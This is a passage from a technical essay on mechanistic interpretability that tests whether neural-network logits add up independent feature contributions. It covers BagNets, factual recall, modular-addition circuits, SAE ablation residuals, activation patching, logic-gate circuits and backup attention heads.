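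A patch therefore contributes the same amount whatever the rest of the image shows, and its position has no effect. An image of five separate wheels would give more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the network ranked the correct class among its top five for 87.6% of photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, it did so for 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, the network that had made deep learning popular in this field. The patches of one photograph are highly correlated, so the network classifies well even though it adds evidence from correlated features. This does not show that each patch contributes its full weight of evidence, because training adjusted all the network's weights together.

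The separate contributions made some errors easy to explain. BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. They misclassified a photograph of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple because the edges of sliced cucumber in the picture looked like those of a green apple.

Brendel and Bethge also tested whether ordinary image classifiers add evidence from separate patches. They divided each image into a grid and masked every second patch in every second row, about a quarter of the image, by replacing each patch with its average colour. If the patches don't interact, masking all of them at once should change the logit by the sum of the changes from masking each one alone:

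ℓ(x) − ℓ(x with all patches masked) = Σ [ℓ(x) − ℓ(x with patch i masked)]

They measured the correlation between the two sides. VGG-16, an older 16-layer network, had few interactions between parts of an image more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks had more. If this pattern holds more widely, additivity is partly a property of weaker models, and later networks should be less additive.

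This test can miss overlap between patches when the overlap is regular. If masking all the patches together always had half the effect of the separate maskings added up, the correlation would still be 1, even though the contributions would be far from additive.

Other comparisons suggested that VGG-16 worked somewhat like a BagNet. The two networks' logits had a correlation of 0.88 when the BagNet used patches of 33 pixels. When the researchers scrambled images to remove overall shapes but keep local textures, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. These results concern similar outputs and sensitivity to texture, so they are only indirect evidence that VGG-16 adds up feature contributions.

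### Factual recall

Chughtai and colleagues looked for additive evidence in the language model Pythia-2.8b. They wrote 106 prompts, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", covering ten relations between a subject and an answer. They kept only prompts for which the right answer had one of the model's ten highest logits.

They used direct logit attribution on the model's attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. A head's output is a weighted sum of information from earlier positions in the text, so they could also split each head's contribution between the words for the subject ("The Colosseum") and the words for the relation ("is in the country of"). This gave four groups of components:

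- **Subject heads** get at least ten times as much of their contribution from the subject as from the relation. They favour facts about the subject, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- **Relation heads** do the opposite and favour many possible answers, such as "Italy", "Spain" and "France".
- **Mixed heads** draw on both.
- **Feed-forward blocks** mostly favour the whole category of possible answers, as the relation heads do.

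The correct answer has the highest logit because both the subject and the relation add to it. Suppose the subject adds 3 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation adds 3 to those of "Italy" and "Spain". If these are the only three words, the subject alone gives "Italy" a probability of 49%, but the subject and relation together give it 91%.

Subject heads also raise the logits of attributes that are irrelevant to the prompt. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises the logit of "basketball". We would expect this if the subject's contribution does not depend on the relation.

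Across all the prompts, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and feed-forward blocks 30%. These figures omit several components that lowered the logit. Lv and colleagues found such suppression in the final layer of every model they studied, which suggests the omitted components could be important.

The next test removed each group's direct effect on the logits while leaving its effect on later components in place. For three of the relations, the loss rose as follows:

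| Relation | Original loss | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads | Without feed-forward blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is in the country of | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| plays the sport of | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

Most groups matter for most relations, though some have little effect in some cases. We can't tell from a rise in loss whether contributions add, because the loss is not a linear function of the logits.

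The better evidence for independence comes from an experiment in which Chughtai and colleagues took the outputs of the top five relation heads from a prompt about one subject and put them into a prompt about another. The model did no worse on average for sports, but the correct answer's lead fell slightly for countries. These heads therefore supply nearly the same evidence whatever the prompt's subject.

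This independence was weaker in a larger model. In Pythia-6.9b, a relation head that received information only from the relation's words still promoted basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham, because earlier layers had copied facts about the subject to the position of the word "sport". When the researchers blocked that copying, the head promoted the same sports for every player. Splitting a contribution by the position it comes from is therefore not the same as splitting it by feature.

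Lv and colleagues describe a less additive process in GPT-2, OPT and Llama-2 models. In their account, attention heads carry the country's name to the end of the prompt, a feed-forward block strengthens or erases the outputs of individual heads, and a deep feed-forward block turns "France" into "Paris". They estimated that in one layer of GPT-2 small, the feed-forward block cancels about 64% of one head's output. Direct logit attribution would credit that head with a contribution that is mostly cancelled later in the model. Chughtai and colleagues studied different models and prompts, so both accounts may be right about the cases they examined.

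*Summing Up The Facts* uses "additive" more broadly than the term is used for an additive logit model. The paper requires several components with different outputs that each raise the correct logit and together do better than any one of them, but it does not require each term to depend on a single feature. Its toy example does meet that stricter condition. To decide whether a number is divisible by 6, a model adds 1 if it is divisible by 2, adds 1 if it is divisible by 3 and subtracts 1.5. The logit is 0.5 when both hold and negative otherwise. Adding the log-odds of two uncertain conditions was a poor way to find out whether both held, but adding works here because each condition is known for certain and the constant sets the threshold. Multiplying all three numbers by 10 would raise the model's confidence for multiples of 6 from 62% to 99%.

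### Modular addition

In modular addition, a network receives two numbers from 0 to p − 1 and must output their sum, wrapping around to 0 after p − 1. Vaintrob cites networks trained on this task as an example where the additive picture is roughly true. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer does this for p = 113. Their model has no LayerNorm, so the final scale is not a problem.

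The model places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a has the angle w(k) × a, where w(k) = 2πk/113. The attention and feed-forward layers combine the two angles, and the logit for a candidate answer c is approximately

Σ α(k) cos[w(k)(a + b − c)]

where α(k) is the weight of frequency k. The sum has only five terms, for the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and it explains 95% of the variance in the logits. Removing any one of these frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing other frequencies did no harm. Using the five-term formula in place of the model's own logits even lowered the test loss, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

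Every term is largest at the correct answer, where the cosine is 1, but one frequency alone barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high still gets 0.998. Adding all five frequencies with equal weight gives the correct answer 5 and that wrong answer 1.4.

The contributions of the frequencies add, but those of the two numbers do not. Within each frequency, the model relies on the identity

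cos[w(a + b)] = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

which multiplies a function of a by a function of b. As with the two coins, neither number alone gives any evidence about the answer.

The model also does not give each frequency its full single-feature log-odds. Because 113 is prime, the exact angle of a + b on any one circle determines the answer, so the other four circles add no information. Adding the terms helps only by widening the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones. Modular addition is therefore evidence that models add terms, but not that each term is the best guess from one feature.

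Later studies revised the explanation of how the multiplication happens. Zhong and colleagues (2023) distinguished networks that multiply in this way ("Clock") from networks that first add the two positions as vectors ("Pizza"). In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of trained networks and concluded that both types do nearly the same thing. In both, first-layer neurons add a cosine of a to a cosine of b, and the products come only from the nonlinear step that follows. They argue that the Clock circuit does not arise naturally in practice.

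He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how single neurons in a two-layer network then combine. Each neuron has one frequency w and its own starting angle φ, and the angle in its output weights is 2φ. Their theory uses neurons that square their input, for which the result can be worked out by hand. The activation is

[cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)]² = [1 + cos(w(a − b))] × [1 + cos(w(a + b) + 2φ)]

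Multiplying this by the output weight cos(wc + 2φ) gives a part proportional to cos[w(a + b − c)], which peaks at the right answer, and other parts that depend on φ. These other parts cancel when summed across neurons if the neurons' starting angles are spread evenly around the circle. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote among noisy voters. The neurons' contributions add by construction, but much of each one is noise that cancels only when the others are included.

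The factor 1 + cos(w(a − b)) remains after the neurons' contributions are added, so the size of each frequency's contribution depends on the difference between the two numbers as well as on their sum. A frequency's term depends on one feature alone only if that feature includes both the difference and the sum. If the network uses all frequencies equally, the logits also have false peaks at 2a and 2b, half as high as the true peak at a + b. This fits He and colleagues' description of the network's output as a "flawed indicator function". But the difference matters little in some networks. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that in networks trained on the task with p = 31, nearly all of the variation in the correct answer's logit remained when the difference was held fixed.

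Whether a logit can be written as a short sum can depend on how the researcher describes the inputs. For modular *multiplication*, the network appears to use all of the usual frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) instead describes each input by an exponent. When p is prime, every number from 1 to p − 1 is a power of some fixed number modulo p, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. With p = 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. In terms of these exponents, the network uses only a few frequencies, and its neurons fall into groups by frequency, as they do for addition. A researcher who fails to find a short sum may therefore only have chosen the wrong features.

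## Testing the sum by removing features together

After writing a logit as a sum of feature contributions, a researcher needs to check whether the model computes it that way. This requires removing at least two features together and comparing the change in the logit with the sum of the changes from removing each feature alone. Removing features only one at a time cannot test this, because any list of separate effects could be the terms of a sum.

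### The test for two features

Suppose the logit difference between two answers is 5.0 on some input. Removing only feature A lowers it to 3.0, a drop of 2.0, and removing only feature B lowers it to 3.5, a drop of 1.5. If the contributions add, removing both lowers it by 3.5, to 1.5.

The interaction contrast measures how far the model departs from this prediction. Here it is 5.0 − 3.5 − 3.0 + d = d − 1.5, where d is the logit difference with neither feature.

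| Logit difference without both | Cost of removing both | Interaction contrast | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 0 | The contributions add |
| 0.0 | 5.0 | −1.5 | Each feature covers for the other |
| 2.8 | 2.2 | +1.3 | Each feature needs the other |

If the logit difference is 0.0 after removing both features, A adds 2.0 when B is present but 3.5 when B is gone. If it is 2.8, A adds only 0.7 without B. This assumes that both features raise the logit difference. If both lower it, the signs swap.

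Large departures do occur in language models. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing a group of attention heads in GPT-2 small together with their backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals add up to. (Their measure of interaction subtracts the separate costs from the joint cost, so its sign is the opposite of the interaction contrast.)

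All four runs need the same reference value for a removed feature. Averaging the contrast over inputs can hide interactions, so it helps to look at each input first. For example, a contrast of 1.5 on half the inputs and −1.5 on the other half averages to zero, even though the features interact on every input.

### Why the test needs logits

The same test on probabilities can show an interaction where there is none. Suppose two features each add exactly 2 to a logit that is 0 without them.

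| Scale | Neither feature | One feature | Both features | Cost of removing one | Cost of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Cross-entropy loss, in nats | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.67 |

On the probability scale, the contrast is −0.28, so the features seem redundant. It was +0.28 in the earlier example where the same contributions were added to a starting logit of −4, so even the sign of the contrast depends on the starting logit.

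The loss has the same problem, and many ablation studies report only the loss. In the table, removing both features raises the loss by about three times the sum of the increases from removing each one separately. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a real example. For each of 50 important SAE features, it splits the feature's contribution into a part parallel to one direction and a part orthogonal to it, then removes each part separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, the loss increases from removing the two parts, totalled over the 50 features, were 0.138 and 0.589 nats. Removing the whole contributions raised the loss by 0.825 nats, more than the parts' sum of 0.727. In Pythia-70M, the sum for the parts was slightly larger than the increase from removing the whole contributions. The paper warns that such effects need not add up, so neither gap is evidence that the parts interact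 on the logit scale.

### Extending the test to 16 features

Sixteen features form 120 pairs, and there are 65,536 ways to keep some of them and remove the rest. That is too many to run on every prompt, so Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, test a random sample. Their procedure for one prompt is:

1. Choose one layer and one token position, and take the 16 SAE features with the highest activations there.
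2. Keep a random subset of the 16, each with probability one-half, and subtract the contributions of the others. Leave the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct.
3. Run the remaining layers and record the model's behaviour, usually as a logit difference.
4. Repeat this for 384 subsets. Fit a sum to 256 of them and test it on the other 128.

The sum has a constant and one term for each feature kept. The SAE additivity residual is the share of the variation in behaviour that the best such sum leaves unexplained:

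SAR₁ = average of [g(S) − a(S)]² / variance of g(S)

Here g(S) is the behaviour when the model keeps subset S, and a(S) is the sum's prediction. A residual of zero means the sum is exact, and 0.05 means it explains 95% of the variance. Adding a term for every pair of features gives a second residual, SAR₂, and the drop from SAR₁ to SAR₂ is the additional share of the variance that the pair terms explain.

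Ma and colleagues prove that SAR₁ directly measures interaction under this sampling scheme. Each pair of features adds to SAR₁ one-sixteenth of its squared interaction contrast, divided by the variance. The contrast is averaged over all the ways to keep or remove the other features. Groups of three or more features add similar terms with smaller weights.

For the two features above, the residual is 0.04 when removing both leaves a lead of 0.0, and 0.14 when it leaves 2.8. In the first case the contrast is −1.5, but the residual is smaller because the features have larger effects overall, which makes the interaction a smaller share of the variance. Adding the separate effects predicts a lead of 1.5 for an input where the actual lead is 0.0, so a researcher who saw only the residual of 0.04 could wrongly conclude that the sum was nearly right.

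A small residual also doesn't show whether the interactions are spread across many pairs or concentrated in a few. Suppose each of 16 features changes the logit by 1 on average and the residual is 0.04, all of it from pairs. All 120 pairs could have a contrast of about 0.15, which hardly matters for most purposes. It's also possible that 119 pairs add exactly and the last has a contrast of 1.6, which is larger than the average effect of either of its features.

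### How additive SAE features are

Ma and colleagues measured the residual in 57 combinations of model, layer and task, across seven language models. The median residual over prompts was positive in all 57. This is unsurprising, because a residual can't be negative and the remaining layers of a transformer are nonlinear. A control with an exactly linear output gave a residual of zero up to rounding error, so the positive medians aren't an artefact of the method.

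At one fixed layer in each of three models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B), a sum of 16 terms left a median of 1.5% to 8.2% of the variance unexplained across six tasks. This is good support for adding feature contributions as an approximation, at least at those layers.

In all three models, residuals were lower for copying a name and for matching a verb to its subject than for recalling a fact. This could mean that factual recall involves more interaction between features, but the researchers also measured it differently. They recorded the answer's raw logit instead of a logit difference, so the measurement also included any shift common to all the logits.

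Earlier layers were usually less additive. For copying in GPT-2 small, the residual was 0.30 at layer 4 and 0.013 at layer 10. In the three main models, the residual fell from the earliest to the latest layer in eight of nine comparisons. The exception was copying in Llama, where it rose from 0.20 to 0.26. The effect of removing a feature near the end of the model passes through fewer nonlinear steps before reaching the logits, so we can infer less from a low residual there about how the model combines evidence.

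To separate the effect of the features from that of the layers that follow, Ma and colleagues repeated the test with rotated coordinates. They replaced the 16 contributions on each prompt with 16 mixtures of them that span the same subspace and have the same total. The comparison is fair because keeping a random half of the mixtures gives activations with the same average and covariance as keeping a random half of the features. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral, the median residual was 0.022 with SAE features and 0.120 with rotated coordinates. SAE features had the lower median in all 18 combinations of model and task, but some differences were very small, such as 0.065 against 0.066 for comparing numbers in Mistral.

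So the near-linearity of the later layers does not fully explain the additivity. The SAE's directions are closer to units that the model combines by addition than arbitrary directions in the same subspace are. However, across six SAEs for one layer of Gemma-3 1B, reconstructing the activations better did not make the sum a better predictor of joint removals. Any relation was weak, with higher reconstruction error going with slightly better predictions.

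### What pairs of features add

A researcher may only need to know which sets of features have larger effects than others. Ma and colleagues measure this with rank fidelity, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual order of the 128 held-out subsets, where 1 is a perfect match. Sums of single terms averaged 0.978 over the 18 combinations of model and task. Adding pair terms raised the average to 0.996 and improved the score in every combination. Replacing the 120 pair terms with 120 random three-feature terms worked less well, so the benefit does not come just from fitting more numbers.

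The plain sum was already very good at ranking. It was less reliable at predicting whether removing a set of features would raise or lower the behaviour relative to the intact model. It got the direction wrong for 5% to 13% of subsets, depending on the model and task. Adding pair terms reduced these errors for every model and task, but the direction was still wrong for 11% of subsets on Gemma's number-comparison task.

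Sums did much worse in an experiment on steering, in which researchers *add* feature directions to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Ma and colleagues took 16 directions that other researchers had published for improving Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. They tried 1,024 combinations, using half for fitting and half for testing.

| Prediction of accuracy after steering | Residual | Rank fidelity |
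|---|---|---|
| One term per direction | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| With pair terms | 0.39 | 0.78 |

Separate effects therefore explained only about a third of the variation in accuracy, so choosing steering directions one at a time and then applying them all together is likely to give unexpected results. But this is weak evidence about whether effects on logits add. Accuracy changes only when a different option gets the highest logit, so it would be nonadditive even if every logit were an exact sum. The 16 directions also belong to 16 different layers, so adding one changes the activations that directions in later layers act on.

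### Fitting error

A reported residual includes both the part of the behaviour that no sum can express and the error from estimating the sum's terms from a limited sample. A single-term model with 16 features has 17 numbers to fit. By the usual least-squares formula, fitting them to 256 subsets makes the residual about 7% too large, which is harmless.

The pairwise model has 137 fitted coefficients, and by the same formula its residual is more than twice as large as it should be. The formula closely matches how the pairwise residual fell when Ma and colleagues increased the fitting subsets from 160 to 256. Pairs therefore explain more than the reported residuals indicate. In the steering experiment, which used 512 subsets for fitting, the corrected residual after pairs would be about 0.28 instead of 0.39.

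With noisier data, fitting error can completely hide the benefit of pair terms. When Ma and colleagues analysed steering separately for each of the test's 14 subjects, with 100 questions per subject, adding pair terms increased the residual for five of them. For law, it rose from 0.77 to 0.93. These increases must come from fitting error, because the best pairwise model can never be worse than the best sum, which is the same model with all pair terms set to zero.

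### What the residual leaves out

The random subsets are unlike the activations that occur in practice. On average, eight of the 16 strongest features are missing, and only one of the 65,536 combinations is the intact activation. The fitted terms are averages over these mostly incomplete activations. In the example where A and B compensate for each other, the best sum gives A a contribution of 2.75, but removing A from the intact model lowers the logit by only 2.0. An explanation of what the model does on ordinary text should use the 2.0 figure.

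Smaller interventions don't solve this. When Ma and colleagues subtracted only half of each removed contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine cases. But any smooth function is close to a straight line over a short enough distance, even if its inputs interact strongly over a longer one. A low residual under small changes is therefore weak evidence that the model simply adds the features' contributions.

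The residual also covers only one layer and one token at a time. In a French text, many tokens indicate that the language is French, so if the feature is removed at one token, later attention heads can still get that information from the others. The residual misses interactions before the chosen layer, such as when mentioning Paris weakens the French feature. It also depends on the number of features used. When Gemma-3 1B compared numbers, the residual rose from 0.046 with six features to 0.087 with 20, so residuals alone aren't enough to compare explanations of different lengths.

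The largest gap in Vaintrob's proposal is that the test doesn't use the data distribution, so it can't show whether the features are correlated or whether each one contributes its full weight of evidence. In the earlier example of two detectors, the residual is zero whether the model gives each detector its full weight of 1.39 or the correct weight of 0.90. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to estimate from the data how strongly each feature predicts the outcome and compare that with the size of the fitted term.

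### A study of gene activity

Joint removals have also produced claims about a very different kind of model. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million single cells. He removed SAE features alone, in pairs and in threes, and measured the effect on other SAE features in a late layer. His main measure, for three features, is

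R = |d(ABC)| / (|d(A)| + |d(B)| + |d(C)|)

where each d is the standardised effect of a removal, the average change divided by a standard deviation. A ratio of 1 means that the effects add. He gives a median of 0.74 for 20 pairs and an average of 0.59 for seven groups of three from the same biological pathway. Among 5,000 effects of removing three features, only seven exceeded the sum of the separate effects. He concludes that the model is highly redundant and has no logic gates that need several of these features at once.

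The 0.74 figure is hard to check. Kendiukhov attributes it to a companion paper, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), but the posted text describes only single removals and says that joint removals "remain unexplored". The pairs within his own groups of three give a similar average, 0.75.

A bigger problem is the standard deviation in d. The companion paper describes computing the mean and variance of the *change* across cells. If d divides by the spread of that change, the ratio falls below 1 even when the effects add perfectly. Suppose two removals have equal effects that vary independently from cell to cell. Removing both doubles the average change but multiplies its spread by only √2, so d grows by a factor of √2 and the ratio is √2/2, or 0.71. For three features it is √3/3, or 0.58. These are close to the reported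 0.74 and 0.59. The effects may still overlap somewhat, because a third removal often added almost nothing after the first two, but the ratios alone are not good evidence of overlap.

Even with a sound measure of effect size, a ratio below 1 would not show redundancy in the usual sense. If two features are redundant because either can replace the other, removing one has little effect and removing both has a large effect, so the joint effect is larger than the sum. In the opening example, the ratio is 5.0/3.5 = 1.43 when either feature can replace the other and 2.2/3.5 = 0.63 when each depends on the other. If an effect requires both features, removing either one eliminates it as fully as removing both, which gives a ratio of 0.5. One would therefore expect a low ratio from the logic gates that Kendiukhov rules out.

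Other arrangements also give low ratios. The features in each group came from layers 0, 5 and 11, so an early feature could act through a later one. Removing the early feature would switch off the later one, and removing both would have no further effect. Downstream SAE features also can't fall below zero. If a feature has strength 2 and each removal alone lowers it by 1.5, removing both lowers it by 2 instead of 3. Since the study did not measure logits, it doesn't show whether Geneformer adds up evidence for its predictions.

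### Deciding whether a sum is good enough

No single residual makes a sum acceptable for every purpose. A researcher should test the sum on the same kind of change that the explanation will have to predict, and use it only if its errors are too small to alter the decision. What this requires depends on the use:

- **Ranking features or combinations on a prompt.** Random subsets are a suitable test, provided that some are held out. The sum is good enough if its errors are smaller than the gaps between the items in the ranking.
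- **Predicting what happens after removing particular features together.** Remove exactly those features and compare the interaction contrast with the predicted lead. In the opening example, the sum predicts that the model will still favour its original answer by 1.5. A contrast of +1.3 makes that prediction inaccurate but leaves the choice of answer unchanged, whereas a contrast of −1.5 removes the lead entirely.
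- **Claiming that an edit will reliably prevent some behaviour.** Average errors are not enough here, because one strong interaction can hide in a small residual. The researcher needs the largest errors over many inputs, and must make the full edit rather than add up the effects of its parts.
- **Claiming that a model treats correlated features as independent.** This needs evidence that the features are correlated in the data, and a contrast near zero when the researcher changes the text itself, not just the activations. If the claim is that each feature contributes its full evidence, the sizes of the terms must also match the data.

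If the sum fails, adding terms for pairs of features is worth trying first, with enough subsets tested to estimate those terms. This is a good fix if the new sum accurately predicts held-out removals and a few pairs account for most of the improvement. If the improvement is spread over dozens of pairs, or large errors remain, the researcher needs to find out how the features affect one another inside the model.

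## Causal analysis of features that interact

A researcher has to intervene on a model to find out how its features affect one another. Recording which features are active and what logit follows isn't enough, even when the features don't interact.

Suppose features A and B are each present in half of all inputs and agree on 90% of them. The logit is 3 when A is present and 0 otherwise, and the model never uses B. Inputs with B also have A 90% of the time, so their average logit is 2.7, while inputs without B average 0.3. A regression of the logit on B alone therefore gives B a coefficient of 2.4, although removing B would not change the logit.

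Regressing on both features gives the right answer, 3 for A and 0 for B, but only if the researcher knows about A and measures it accurately. If the SAE direction for A is wrong on a random 10% of inputs, that direction and B are equally good indicators of the real A, and the regression coefficient for each is 1.46. Ablating B avoids this mistake because it changes B without changing A.

### Noising and denoising

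Ablation shows what happens when a part is missing. To find out how parts combine, researchers often use activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, start from two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" (the clean prompt) and "The Louvre is in" (the corrupted prompt). They then patch in either direction:

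- **Noising** runs the clean prompt but gives one part of the model the activations it had on the corrupted prompt. If the lead of "Rome" over "Paris" falls, the model needs that part to maintain the behaviour.
- **Denoising** runs the corrupted prompt but gives one part its clean activations. If the lead of "Rome" comes back, that part is enough to restore the behaviour.

Noising is resample ablation with a deliberately chosen second input, and that choice limits what the test can find. Swapping the landmark reveals parts of the model that depend on the landmark. A part that only raises the logits of city names in general has nearly the same activations on both prompts, so neither noising nor denoising detects it. A researcher studying the language of the text would instead keep the Colosseum and translate the sentence into Italian.

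Denoising can also give a false positive. On the corrupted prompt the model favours "Paris", so a patch that merely damages the model tends to lower that logit and shift the logit difference towards "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two logits separately as well as their difference.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Noising and denoising the same part can give very different results, depending on how it combines with other parts. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) define three kinds of gate for a component that receives several inputs. An AND gate responds only if all its inputs are present, an OR gate responds if at least one is, and an ADDER gate sums them.

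Each gate is built in a toy transformer with two attention heads. Both heads send a signal of 1, except in the ADDER gate, where the second sends 1.5. If x is the total signal, the AND gate computes max(0, x − 1), the OR gate computes 1 − max(0, 1 − x), and the ADDER gate computes max(0, x).

| Gate | Both inputs clean | Only the first | Only the second | Neither | Effect of noising the first | Effect of denoising the first |
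|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In an AND gate, noising either input stops the output, so noising finds both inputs. Denoising only one input does not restore the output, because the other is still corrupted. In an OR gate, noising one input has no effect because the other still produces the output, but denoising either one restores it. Both methods find all the inputs of an ADDER gate.

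For two inputs, the effect of noising minus the effect of denoising is exactly the interaction contrast, which is 1 for the AND gate, −1 for the OR gate and 0 for the ADDER gate. So two prompts and both kinds of patching give the same information as the four runs of the earlier test, as long as nothing else relevant differs between the prompts. Otherwise, the result also includes the patched part's interactions with the other parts that differ.

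This is a problem for studies that patch in only one direction. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual estimate of a component's effect also contains interaction effects, which depend on the states of other components. In GPT-2's circuit for completing names, the researchers find that components whose importance depends on others can look unimportant or far too important. Both errors can arise in the toy gates. Noising gives each input of the OR gate an effect of 0 and each input of the AND gate an effect of 1, so the AND gate's effects add up to 2 even though its output is only 1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also find that changing the estimator or the unit of analysis does not reliably remove the problem.

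Automated searches for circuits have similar trouble. Many test connections one at a time and permanently delete any that can be noised with little effect. In an OR gate, such a search deletes the first input it tests and then keeps the second, because the output now depends on it. The resulting circuit reproduces the model's behaviour perfectly but includes only one of the two inputs, and which one depends on the search order. Gradient-based methods miss both inputs, because they estimate the effect of each with the other intact.

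The inputs that a complete list must include therefore depend on its purpose. Chen and colleagues prove, for circuits made of these gates, that reproducing a behaviour requires every input of each AND gate and any one input of each OR gate. Removing the behaviour requires every input of each OR gate and any one input of each AND gate, so a circuit that reproduces a behaviour can omit inputs needed to disable it. Both purposes require every input of the ADDER gates.

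### Finding the gates in a real model

Chen and colleagues classify connections by running a circuit search twice, once with noising and once with denoising. They assign a connection to an AND gate if only the noising search finds it, to an OR gate if only the denoising search finds it, and to an ADDER gate if both do.

In GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name, the AND gates mostly joined components with different functions. For example, the heads that continue repeated patterns needed input both from heads that detect a repeated word and from heads that record the previous word. The OR gates mostly joined components with the same function, which suggests that these components back each other up. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output, and the final logits combined the outputs of the three main heads that copy the name. These results moderately support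 the view that contributions add near the end of the model and interact more in the steps before that.

This classification is rough because it depends on how many connections each search keeps. If the noising search keeps more, some ADDER connections look like AND connections. Chen and colleagues therefore keep equal numbers from both searches, which reduces this error but doesn't show that each label is right. In the earlier example, removing a feature lowered the logit by 2.0 with its partner present and by 3.5 without it. Both effects are large, so both searches would find the feature and it would be labeled additive under the rule, despite a contrast of −1.5. An exclusive-or could get the same label, because changing either input alone always changes the output. Comparing the signed sizes of the two effects avoids both mistakes.

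Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that circuits from the combined search reproduce the model's output no better than circuits from noising alone. But the combined circuits are more complete, in that removing them hurts the model's performance on the task more.

### Backup heads

Backup components are the best-known OR gates in language models. If a backup compensated perfectly, removing the main component would have no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda are not very concerned about this, because *The Hydra Effect* found that backups restore only about 70% of the lost effect, so removing the main component still has a detectable effect.

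Compensation can be more complete than that. Gong and colleagues studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for which GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" to "John" by an average logit difference of 2.57. Earlier research had identified three main heads that copy the right name and eight backups. The table gives the drop in the logit difference when Gong and colleagues removed these heads:

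| Heads removed | Sum of the separate effects | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 main heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

By direct logit attribution, the three main heads contribute 2.52 to the logit difference, but when they are removed, the rest of the model makes up about nine-tenths of that amount. Removing the eight backup heads lowers the logit difference by 0.30 while the main heads are intact and by 1.02 once they are gone, an interaction contrast of −0.72 between the two groups. Testing only the main heads would misleadingly suggest that their contributions add and that they hardly matter.

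The backups account for only about half of the compensation. After the main heads were removed, the backups' direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11. The contribution of the other 133 heads rose from -0.77 to 0.39, a gain of 1.16. Listing only the 11 named heads in this circuit therefore leaves out much of the compensation.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues propose a way to find backups called conditional co-ablation. The researcher first chooses a set S of main components, then measures the effect of removing each other component u twice, with S intact and with S removed:

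d(u) = z(intact) − z(without u)

d(u | S) = z(without S) − z(without S and u)

Here z is the list of logits for the whole vocabulary. The method ranks components by how much the size of the effect grows:

growth(u) = E[d(u | S)] − E[d(u)]

For one prompt, E is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each word weighted by the intact model's probability for it. A shift common to all logits doesn't affect the variance, and the weights make plausible words count more. The researcher averages E over prompts and doesn't need to know the right answer to any of them.

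The change from d(u) to d(u | S) contains every interaction between u and the members of S. To see this, write I(u, s) for the part of a joint effect that the separate effects leave unexplained:

I(u, s) = d(u and s) − d(u) − d(s)

This is the interaction contrast with its sign reversed. A three-way term I(u, s, t) is whatever remains of the joint effect of three components after subtracting the single effects and the pair terms, and so on for larger groups. The joint effect of any group is then the sum of the terms for all its subsets. Since d(u | S) is the effect of removing S and u minus the effect of removing S alone, every term without u cancels, which leaves

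d(u | S) = d(u) + Σ I(u, s) + Σ I(u, s, t) + …

With three main heads, the sums contain three pair terms, three three-way terms and one four-way term. Conditional co-ablation measures only their total. Terms with opposite signs can cancel, so a zero total does not prove that u has no interactions with S.

The ranking also depends on a component's initial importance, because E grows with the square of the effect. If an effect grows from 1 to 1.5, its square grows by 1.25, but if an effect grows from 0 to 1, its square grows by only 1. A component that was already important can therefore rank above one that was dormant, even if its effect grew less.

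### Why the intact model can hide a backup

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are undetectable from measurements of one component at a time in the intact model. Their example comes down to this formula:

logit = q + (1 − q) × a

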